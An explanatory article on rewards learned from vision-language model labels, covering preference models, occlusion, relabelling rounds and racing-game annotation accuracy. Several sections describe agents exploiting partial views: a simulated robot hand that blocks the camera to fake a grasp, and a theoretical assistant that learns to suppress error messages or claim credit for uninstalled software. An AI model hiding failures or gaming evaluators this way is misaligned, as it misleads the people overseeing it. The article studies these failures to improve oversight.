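# Where rewards learned from vision-language model labels fail, and whether a second round of labelling corrects them

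## How a model's labels become a reward, and what the labels can miss

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action according to its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. The action changes the state of the environment, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task such as putting a cup on a plate with a robot arm has no built-in score, so someone has to supply a reward.

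Engineers can write the reward by hand, but computing it may require extra sensors. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) cite robots that needed accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. A hand-written reward can also have flaws that show up only after an agent has learned from it. In their tests, a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. They trained it to use both legs with 200 human comparisons of short clips.

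Learning a reward from judgments has since become common, and a foundation model now often makes those judgments instead of a person. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, and a vision-language model is a foundation model that takes images as well as text. The annotator is the person or model that labels the agent's behaviour, and the annotation set is the set of observations it has labelled. The reward model is the function that scores the agent's observations during training.

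### From labels to a reward

The simplest label records whether the task succeeded. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a classifier learned to tell images of the finished task from other images, and the robot's reward came from the classifier's output.

Ratings are a finer kind of label. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had the vision-language model Gemini grade segments of behaviour on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". They then trained a network so that its total reward for each segment falls within the range for that segment's grade.

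A progress score gives the share of the task that is complete. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is harder to get right than a verdict on success, because the model has to place the current moment within a longer execution. Many systems assume that later frames of a successful demonstration show more progress, which is wrong when the robot stalls or undoes its own work. Methods vary widely, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 of them by the question that each output answers.

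Pairwise preferences need an extra step, because "clip A is better than clip B" is not a number that an agent can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied to short clips of an agent's behaviour. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's scores over clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The probability that the annotator prefers A is then

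P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

For each comparison, the loss is −ln P of the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. The formula gives P(A over B) = 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training pushes the scores much harder in the other direction. If the annotator sees the same pair many times and picks A three times out of four, training moves the gap towards ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding 10 to both sums changes no probability, because the formula depends only on the gap, just as Elo predictions in chess depend only on the difference between the players' ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the formula as a useful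 approximation of how people choose, and it is at most a useful approximation of how a vision-language model chooses.

In all of these designs, the annotator labels a sample of behaviour and a separate network learns from the labels. The network is small enough to run at every step, and it has to extrapolate to every observation the annotator never labelled. In RL-VLM-F, for example, the annotator is a vision-language model that compares pairs of images.

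The alternative is to let the foundation model score each observation directly. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into vectors that can be compared. The reward was the cosine similarity between the vectors for the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Direct scoring requires neither an annotation set nor training a reward model. The score roughly measures how well the image matches the sentence, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a semantic prior, not a calibrated measure of progress. They also note that large vision-language models are too slow to query at every control step.

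### Coverage, evidence and annotator error

A learned reward can be wrong for three reasons, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The reward model may have to score an out-of-distribution state, meaning one unlike anything the annotation set covers. For example, if every labelled frame shows an arm near a drawer, the model's score for an arm that has knocked over the whole cabinet is an extrapolation, and it may be high.

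An image may not contain enough evidence to determine the correct label. If a gripper blocks the camera's view of the space between its fingers, even a careful labeller can't tell from the image whether an object is there. This is called partial observability, and a common cause is occlusion, in which one thing blocks the view of another.

*Annotator error* occurs when the picture shows enough to label it correctly, but the annotator misreads it. For example, the cup is clearly beside the plate, but the annotator labels it as on the plate.

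Each of these can produce a false positive, which is a high reward or a success label for behaviour that did not achieve the task. They can also occur together, and the reward curve alone is not enough to distinguish them.

A state can be out-of-distribution in two ways. It may be unlike the states in the annotation set even though the annotator would label it correctly if asked, in which case new labels fix the problem. Or its images may be unlike anything in the annotator's own training data. New labels then come from the same unreliable annotator, so this problem belongs under annotator error.

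The 2023 CLIP experiments are an early example of images unfamiliar to the annotator. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, and a human rater counted an episode as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of the time steps. The robot succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera was also repositioned. The task and the sentence describing it stayed the same. The last nine points may have come from a clearer view of the robot rather than more familiar images, since the original camera moved with the robot and could make some poses impossible to judge.

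MountainCar is a standard task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. With the plain line-drawn version, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but had a poor shape elsewhere, and the researchers could not train a successful agent with that reward. After they added textures to the car and the mountain, agents reached 100% success for most settings of the method.

A better annotator also helps. Three of four CLIP models gave a success rate of zero on kneeling, and only the largest did better. A summary of the work, *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), adds that smaller CLIP models had led to some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores highly under the reward model without achieving the task. This disappeared with the bigger models. CLIP is a weak annotator by present standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current annotators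 perform. The mechanism is general, though, and running the same CLIP model a second time over the same kind of image would have returned the same scores.

### Which errors more labels remove

A little algebra shows what a reward model learns when it has plenty of labels. Let o be an observation, y the label for it, and r̂(o) the reward model's score. Under squared loss the expected error for that observation splits into two parts:

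E[(r̂(o) − y)² | o] = (r̂(o) − m(o))² + Var(y | o), where m(o) = E[y | o].

The score appears only in the first part, which falls to zero when r̂(o) equals m(o), the mean label. If the labels are correct on average, m(o) is the mean true reward over all the situations that produce this observation. The variance stays whatever the reward model does. (With yes-or-no labels and the logarithmic loss usual for classifiers, the best score is the same mean.)

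Suppose a gripper hides the object in 100 frames that look identical to the main camera. The fingers hold the object in 30 of them and have closed on nothing in the other 70. If a real grasp is labelled 1 and an empty one 0, the best score that any function of the image can give these frames is 0.3, with a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ten thousand more frames from the same robot would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but would not reduce that error.

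Adding another measurement does help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of two classes of data that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate when it has two. *JUCAL* (2026) states this as a rule of thumb that more samples reduce a learner's ignorance of the pattern, and more features per sample reduce the randomness that the pattern doesn't explain. For the gripper, the extra feature is the view from a second camera. If the reward model also receives that view, the 100 frames are no longer identical, and the model can score each one 1 or 0 as appropriate.

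The rule needs a correction for coverage, because the extra samples must come from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label in region 1 depends on a hidden bit that has no effect on the data in region 0. Even a million labels from region 0 carry no information about the bit, but a single noiseless label from region 1 reveals it. If only a small share η of the data falls in region 1, the number of labels the learner needs grows as 1/η. Similarly, if the decisive state appears in only one of every 10,000 frames in a reward model's annotation set, 500 labels on randomly chosen frames will probably miss it.

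On-policy data, the observations that the agent produces as it currently behaves, change that share. Once an agent has found a state that the reward model overrates, it returns there repeatedly, so even a small sample of its behaviour contains many examples of the error. In a relabelling round, the annotator therefore labels fresh on-policy data, and the reward model is trained again with the new labels included.

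In the gripper example, suppose the agent trains against the score of 0.3 and finds the hiding pose easier to reach than a grasp that the camera can confirm. It learns to seek the pose, and only 5% of the new frames showing the pose contain a real grasp. The reward model still gives these frames 0.3, six times the correct score. An annotator with a second camera labels them correctly, and a reward model fitted to those labels lowers the score to 0.05. If the annotator instead receives the same image as the reward model and always answers "grasped", the score is 1 both before and after the agent changes its behaviour, so the second round of labels adds no information.

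The correction is only partial if retraining keeps the 100 old frames and adds 100 new ones, because the mean label is then 35/200, or 0.175. Even a score of 0.05 is an average, so the few real grasps in that pose now receive almost no reward, and the agent has a reason to avoid the pose even where it is the right way to pick up the object. If the agent later really does grasp the object from the same angle, the score will be too low until somebody labels again.

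*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The paper models a human evaluator who sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares behaviour by its expected return under that belief. When a given state always produces the same observation, a standard reward-learning method recovers, up to a constant, the return as it looks to the evaluator. An agent that maximises this return can do well by hiding failures. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed them, so even unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs cannot reveal whether one outcome is better than the other.

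The gap between apparent and true return would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment. In the gripper example, such an annotator would know that this robot, in this pose, holds the object one time in twenty. A vision-language model that receives a single frame lacks this information unless the prompt includes it.

Annotator errors can also be random or systematic. If an annotator flips one yes-or-no label in five at random, the mean label is 0.8 for true successes and 0.2 for failures. Successes still average higher than failures, and more labels make the difference clearer. Luu and colleagues trained with mean absolute error instead of the usual cross-entropy because it tolerates noisy labels better. If the annotator makes the same mistake on every picture of a certain kind, the errors don't average out, and each further label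 strengthens the reward model's wrong prediction.

### Rewards that depend on history

Sometimes the missing evidence is a past event that no image of the present can show. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a small navigation task in which an agent earns nothing for reaching a treasure zone unless it has first picked up a key. The state contains only the agent's position, so an agent standing on the treasure has the same state with or without the key.

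Suppose the agent had the key in half of the labelled visits to the treasure. A reward model that receives only the agent's position will assign the treasure half its value, so an agent trained on that score can skip the key and walk straight to the treasure. A round of relabelling on this behaviour then lowers the score to nearly zero, even for an agent that did fetch the key. The labels are correct in both rounds, but the reward model's input doesn't include whether the agent has the key.

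Early and colleagues add a memory to the reward model. The return becomes G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where s_t is the state, a_t the action, and h a hidden state updated at each step by a learned rule, h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t). They fit R and δ together, using a recurrent network and labels for whole trajectories. They also pass the hidden state to the agent, because the right action also depends on whether the agent has the key. Agents trained this way matched, and in some cases beat, agents with direct access to the true hidden state and reward. The labels came from a program with access to the correct answer, so these tests evaluate the reward model's memory but not whether an annotator would have noticed the key.

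Such cases are common in robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a robot has to move several objects one after another, the first pick and the second look almost the same, although the task state (the conditions that hold at that moment) is different. Luu and colleagues found single images adequate for tasks with simple descriptions but often inadequate for compound tasks, so they gave the annotator segments of several images for the compound ones. A segment helps only if it includes the decisive event. A system with a longer memory can infer the hidden state with a learned model of the environment, as in the setting that *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses, but mistakes in that model carry over into the reward.

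### Relabelling, and where the hope in it comes from

"Relabelling" has two meanings in this literature, and the algorithm of Luu and colleagues includes both. At regular intervals, the system draws segments from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience, and has the vision-language model rate them. The reward model trains on the enlarged set of ratings. The system then replaces every stored reward in the buffer with the updated reward model's output. Luu and colleagues use the word "relabel" only for this last step, as Lee and colleagues had done.

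Recomputing stored rewards ensures that an agent learning from old experience doesn't mix rewards from several versions of the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that this improved learning significantly in a test with a simulated four-legged robot. But recomputation adds no new labels, so if the updated reward model overrates the hiding pose, every stored frame of that pose gets the inflated value. Only queries to the annotator can correct such an error, and they correspond to a relabelling round to the extent that the sampled segments show the agent's current behaviour. Random draws from the buffer dilute this on-policy data because the buffer also holds older behaviour.

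The case for labelling what the learner itself does goes back to imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe how the obvious method, training a policy on the states the expert visits, can fail. One mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to err again. If the policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states and the penalty per step is at most 1, the extra penalty over T steps can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that bound is 100, which is equivalent to failing at every step.

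Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current policy, records the states it reaches, and collects what the expert would have done in each. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has a low error on the states it visits itself, close to the error of the best single policy in hindsight. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T rather than T². In the example, the extra cost would be about 1 plus a constant if the error rate on the policy's own states were also 1%.

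*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that agents learn to exploit a frozen reward, one that isn't updated during training, and proposes giving feedback during training so that the reward model adapts to the states the agent visits. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* applies this by having a user label whether states the robot has reached are successes. The user doesn't have to anticipate every failure, because the robot produces the ones that matter.

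DAgger's guarantee assumes conditions that a vision-language annotator may not meet. DAgger aims to copy the expert and treats the expert's answers as correct, so a policy that perfectly copies a mistaken expert has zero error. The guarantee is also relative to the best policy available to the learner. If the learner's observations leave out something the expert relies on, even that policy errs often, and more rounds do not help.

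The learner's objective also differs. DAgger trains the policy to agree with the expert, so training doesn't push it towards states where the labels are wrong. An agent that maximises a learned reward is pushed towards states where that reward is too high, including those the annotator will overrate again in a second round of labelling.

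## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp: human labels in 2017

People made this kind of labelling error before vision-language models did. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (June 2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a failure that the paper does not mention. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, and the evaluators took this for a grasp.

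### The view from one camera

The evaluators judged reasonably given what they could see. In the image from a single camera, two things on the same line of sight overlap however far apart they are. Size is a weak clue to depth, since a hand 90 centimetres from the camera looks only 11% larger than the same hand at 100 centimetres. The hand also hides the gap between itself and the object. Early in training, a hand that overlaps the object in the image is probably closer to it than one that doesn't, so a preference for overlap is useful guidance. The preference becomes harmful once the agent finds a way to produce the overlap without reaching the object.

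The researchers added thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easy to estimate. OpenAI writes that this addressed the problem but gives no success rates from before or after. The case is therefore good evidence of the mechanism but little evidence of how often it occurs.

Fresh labels alone had not prevented the false grasp, and the remedy was to change what the evaluators saw. The algorithm showed them new clips throughout training, so they were already judging the agent's current behaviour while it learned to fool them.

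In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model received measurements of the robot's state, not the video. If the hand's reward model worked the same way, it may have had enough information to tell a real grasp from a false one, but the labellers credited both equally. Lines that helped only the labellers would then have been enough. A reward model that scores images would also need the depth cue in its own input.

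Christiano and colleagues dealt with two other things that evaluators couldn't see. The standard versions of their robotics tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which aren't visible in video, so the researchers dropped the penalty from the objective. In a balancing task, the pendulum could leave the screen. Evaluators could answer "can't tell", and the system discarded the comparison. But if one clip showed an upright pendulum and the other showed none, the instructions were to prefer the clip with the upright pendulum. That rule gives an agent no reason to hide a fallen pendulum off screen, though it also marks down an upright one that is out of view.

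### Labels throughout training, or only at the start

The same paper contains an early test of labelling on-policy data. For the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons normally came from an untrained policy. The rest were collected during training at a falling rate, which had halved after two million time steps. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which limits how much old labels can dilute new ones.

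For the comparison, the researchers collected all the labels at the start and then kept the reward model fixed. They ran both versions on simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and on Atari games, with roughly 5,500 labels and three runs each. A program supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more true reward.

Agents trained on the early labels alone performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to changes in the states the agent visits, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. Maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

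The likely reason is that a player who moves at random loses nearly every rally. Its clips contain many lost points and very few won ones, so the reward model learns from the labels that missing the ball is bad, but almost nothing about getting it past the opponent. Once the agent can return every ball, it reaches situations that the annotation set barely covers. New comparisons would then include pairs in which one rally ends in a point and the other doesn't, and these are easy to label correctly.

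The runs with human labels suggest that the timing of labels also matters. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule. The researchers also suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space, which might explain why human labels sometimes led to worse results than the program's.

This is good evidence that labels need to be collected as the agent reaches new states. It doesn't show that new labels correct errors caused by occlusion, because the program that supplied them had access to the true reward and didn't depend on a camera view. In the game Q\*bert, agents trained on the program's labels eventually came close to agents trained on the real score, but with labels from people who saw only short clips, also collected throughout training, the agent never got past the first level.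 The researchers suggest this may be because such clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge.

### What an agent learns from a partial view

Seven years later, Lang and colleagues analysed theoretically what happens when evaluators see only part of the situation. Such evaluators compare clips by the return they expect from what they see, so standard reward learning recovers this apparent return rather than the true one.

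Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of states s, and G_obs(s) the return that the evaluator expects after seeing the observations that s produces. The two possible errors are

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A policy's mean errors, true value J and apparent value J_obs are averages over everything it does. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which in their theorem is truly optimal.

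*Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has both a higher mean overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and the robot hand would fit it. *Overjustification* means that the policy has both a lower mean underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference, so the agent gives up real performance to make its work visible. Their everyday example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

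The main theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look equally good, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the mean overestimation minus the mean underestimation. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows, which means that mean overestimation has gone up, mean underestimation has gone down, or both.

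In their example, an assistant that can suppress error messages has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes having failures hidden. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the driver (total 1) or hidden a failure (total 1 − 6 = −5).

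Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and an evaluator who sees the silent log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The evaluator therefore values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the agent suppresses errors, it earns 11 half the time and appears to earn −2 otherwise, for an apparent average of 4.5. The true average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. With ordinary logging, the true and apparent averages are both 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. The agent therefore learns to hide errors, although ordinary logging has the higher true average.

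The table also includes a second case, in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and, when the log is silent, the evaluator is 90% sure that the installation failed.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
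| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a concealed failure. A visible failure looks better than silence, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten, which is an example of overjustification.

Whether the agent benefits from hiding a failure depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. A visible failure is worth −4 in total, and a silent log looks worth 1 − 6q, where q is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, so hiding looks better whenever q is below 5/6. In this model, a relabelling round changes the agent's choice if the evaluators have become suspicious enough or can see more than the log. People who have caught the trick once may well become suspicious, but a vision-language model that receives the same prompt and the same kind of picture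 has no new information that would raise q.

### When the true objective can be recovered

Suppose the system interprets the comparisons using an exact model of what the evaluator sees and believes. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons then determine the return function only up to a constant and a set of possible changes, which they call the ambiguity and write as ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B represents the evaluator's beliefs, and Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence. A change to the return belongs to the ambiguity if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it and if it averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every possible observation. If only the zero change meets both conditions, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

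The CUDA example fails this test. Successes with and without error suppression look the same. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to successes with suppression and subtracting 100 from those without it leaves every comparison unchanged. An agent trained on the altered rewards would always suppress errors.

A second example passes. The assistant installs Python and then tries to install a package called NumPy, which leaves no message if it succeeds. A silent log therefore means either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it, and success is actually worth 5 points more. An evaluator who is 90% confident of success values the silent log at 4.5 points more than stopping. In simulation, the standard algorithm taught the agent to stop after installing Python and receive credit for a NumPy installation it hadn't attempted.

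A system that knows the evaluator's 90% can still recover the true values. Other logs show how much worse a visible failure is than doing nothing, and the value of installing Python and then visibly failing. Together these give the value of installing Python and stopping. The system can then divide the remaining 4.5 by 0.9 to get 5.

Timing can also supply the missing evidence. In another example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. An evaluator who knows the agent's policy assigns them different odds after a short gap than after a long one. This gives two equations for the two unknown rewards, more than a single frame could provide.

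Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four settings of the two software examples. The standard method failed in all four. The corrected method found the truly best policy in three, but still led to hidden errors in the first case of the table. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicts a remaining ambiguity there as well. They also show that correcting for the evaluator's view can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem, depending on which of the return functions that fit the comparisons is used.

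The corrected method takes as input the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody knows exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. The method also makes the strong assumptions that the evaluator computes expected returns over whole sequences of states and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with one fixed set of values. But the belief can be any probability distribution, so the model could also describe a vision-language annotator that consistently misreads a certain view.

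This model leaves out evaluators' beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which these beliefs affected people's preferences. An evaluator who wrongly expects the trained agent to act perfectly may prefer the start of a route that the agent cannot finish safely.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace beliefs about whole sequences of states with beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The value an evaluator places on each feature is unknown, and a rating is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. An evaluator may praise a hand that is only in front of the ball, believing that it holds the ball. A system with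 an accurate model of that belief can attribute the praise to grasping and reward only real grasps.

This works even when some ratings are based on a mistake, provided that other ratings show the value of the feature the evaluator missed. In one of their examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any sample, the ratings are compatible with a reward function that favours flaws. Adding one sample with a flaw that the evaluator does notice is enough to determine the value of flaws, and the earlier mistake then does no harm.

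Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the evaluator's exact list of features if it can express the same values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a foundation model but have not tested this. The method also requires knowing which features are actually present, which for the hand means whether the fingers touch the ball. A simulator can supply this directly, while a physical robot would need a touch sensor or another camera.

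## Racing-game footage labelled every six frames

In 2026, two researchers trained an agent to drive in the racing game Trackmania without using any rewards from the game's engine. They started with 25,000 frames of human play at 20 frames a second, or about 21 minutes of driving. The vision-language model Qwen-3.5 labelled every sixth frame by answering three questions: whether the car was in the middle of the road, whether it was moving forward, and whether it was hitting a barrier. The researchers then interpolated between the labels to give every frame a reward for each question.

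The agent learned from this recording by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of past behaviour and no new trial and error. Each recorded frame has a return for each question, which is the sum of the rewards that followed. The agent learned which actions went with which returns, rather than simply maximising the rewards. A user can then request returns, such as plenty of forward motion and few barrier hits, and the agent chooses actions that fit the request, so one recording can produce several driving styles. The researchers also trained the agent to predict the rewards.

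Label errors cause different damage here than they did with OpenAI's robot hand. If Qwen misses a barrier hit, the steering that caused it counts as clean driving, and the agent may repeat it when a user asks for clean driving. But the agent doesn't seek out states that the labels overrate, because it trains only on what a person did. Its main weakness is the limited coverage of its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking such an agent for a return far above any in its data requires it to extrapolate, and training does not constrain what it does then.

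### High accuracy on an event that rarely happens

The predicted rewards were very good for one question and poor for another. The researchers measured them with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported events that are real) and recall (the share of real events that get reported). With TP for correctly reported events, FP for false alarms and FN for missed events,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

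The F1 score was 96% for moving forward and about 70% for mid-road. For barrier hits it was 26% or 13%, depending on the driving style the user requested.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, was much higher than F1 for barrier hits, at 86 to 91%, because it includes correct "no hit" answers for frames in which nothing happens. An accuracy of 91% means 90 errors in 1,000 frames, which with an F1 of 26% implies only about 16 correctly reported hits. If half the errors were false alarms and half were misses, there were about 61 real hits, and a program that always answered "no hit" would have been 94% accurate. Across all combinations of the reported figures, there are 7 to 25 correctly reported hits and 90 to 140 errors per 1,000 frames.

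The 96% F1 for forward motion needs a similar check. A program that always answers "yes" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of frames in which the car moves forward. If that share is 92%, the program's F1 is 96%. Cars in a racing game move forward most of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the system can detect a car that has stopped or is reversing.

### Why barrier hits go missing

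Six frames at 20 Hz last 0.3 seconds, and the researchers point out that some events are shorter. If a car scrapes a barrier for two frames, an annotator that judges only the labelled frames has a one in three chance of being shown the contact.

Interpolation adds another error. If it is linear, a single "hit" label produces a reward signal that climbs from 0 to 1 over six frames and falls back over the next six, for a total of 6. The scrape lasted only two frames, so sampling every six frames catches it one time in three. It counts as 6 when caught and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct total of 2. The barrier return can therefore be about right over a long recording while the labels around any particular hit are wrong. A detected hit also penalises frames up to a quarter of a second before the contact. Labelling more footage at the same interval would not remove this error, but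 labelling every frame would, with six times as many queries.

Tests on other videos suggest that a shorter interval would help, but not enough. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that depend on brief events, most of them no longer than a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame a second and 38.3% at five, but did no better at 16. The large Qwen3.5 model improved from 22.8% at one frame a second to 27.1% at 16. Human reviewers found that, for each of four open models, frames sampled at eight a second contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions. The models answered only 21 to 32% of those questions correctly, so most of the remaining errors came from the models rather than from missing frames.

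*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest laboratory equivalent of a barrier hit, a ball bouncing off a wall. Gemini 3.6 Flash was asked to count such contacts in animated clips. It was right in 19.6% of clips at about one frame a second and in 29.3% at four. When it was given three frames around each contact, the figure rose to 68.6%, though it could have found the answer by counting the groups of frames. At four frames a second, nearly all the correct counts came with badly wrong times for the contacts. If a reward arrives at the wrong moment, the agent learns to associate the hit with the wrong steering.

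Baskar and colleagues also found that Gemini correctly counted lasting changes of state in 37.1% of clips but brief blinks in only 6.4%. The clips differed in other ways too, so duration may not explain the whole gap. Still, the order is the same as in Trackmania, where forward motion lasts for seconds and a scrape ends almost at once.

The researchers also blame low resolution. If a 12-pixel gap separates the car from the barrier in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the gap is only 3 pixels in a copy 480 pixels wide, and a near miss looks much like a hit. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) used printed codes to measure how small a detail models can read. On a small image, the seven models they tested needed capital letters about 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half of the codes, and no model read any code when the letters were less than half the height it needed to do that. These figures are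 for printed letters, not gaps beside a moving car, so they don't give a threshold for barrier hits, but they show how abruptly small details disappear.

Going back to the original footage might make the gap visible again. When Vohra and Xu sent large photos together with up to nine tiles cut from the original, accuracy rose by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. But more pixels don't always help. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested images enlarged without any added detail. Several older models improved at 1.5 times the original size before getting worse, and others got worse immediately. Finding the right resolution therefore requires testing the particular annotator. The agent's own images also have to be large enough to show the gap.

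The researchers also cite class imbalance as an explanation, meaning that hits are rare. A model trained on such data has few hits to learn from, and it can keep its average error low by predicting almost none.

The requested driving style changes how often hits occur, which changes F1 even if the predictor stays equally good. Suppose a hypothetical predictor detects half of all hits and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other frames. If 40 frames in 1,000 contain a hit, it makes 20 correct reports, 20 misses and 96 false alarms, for an F1 of 26%. If only 16 contain a hit, F1 falls to 13%. Accuracy is 88 to 89% in both cases. The difference between the two Trackmania scores could therefore come entirely from the number of hits, but a different style also takes the car to different places and angles, where the predictions may be worse. Measuring recall and the false-alarm rate for each style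 would separate these possibilities.

### How often the annotator itself is wrong

In a companion study, the researchers tested the annotators, which are vision-language models, directly and found that they often fail basic questions about racing games. They compared the models' answers with a small reference set labelled by one person. Wreckfest, a racing game with frequent collisions, was especially hard. The table gives each model's F1 in per cent for its plain answers and for those answers after a simple linear model combined them using their correlations.

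| Annotator | Mid-road, plain | Mid-road, mixed | Forward, plain | Forward, mixed | Barrier hit, plain | Barrier hit, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 37.5 | 55.4 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 9.7 | 50.7 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 41.9 | 46.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |

Mixing improved eight of the nine scores. It can work because the questions are related. A car touching a barrier, for instance, is probably not in the middle of the road. Nemotron's mid-road score rose the most, from 9.7% to 50.7%, which suggests that the plain answers contained useful information even though they were mostly wrong. Barrier-hit scores improved much less, and the best was still only 21.9%. If the image doesn't show the contact, the other answers offer only indirect clues to it.

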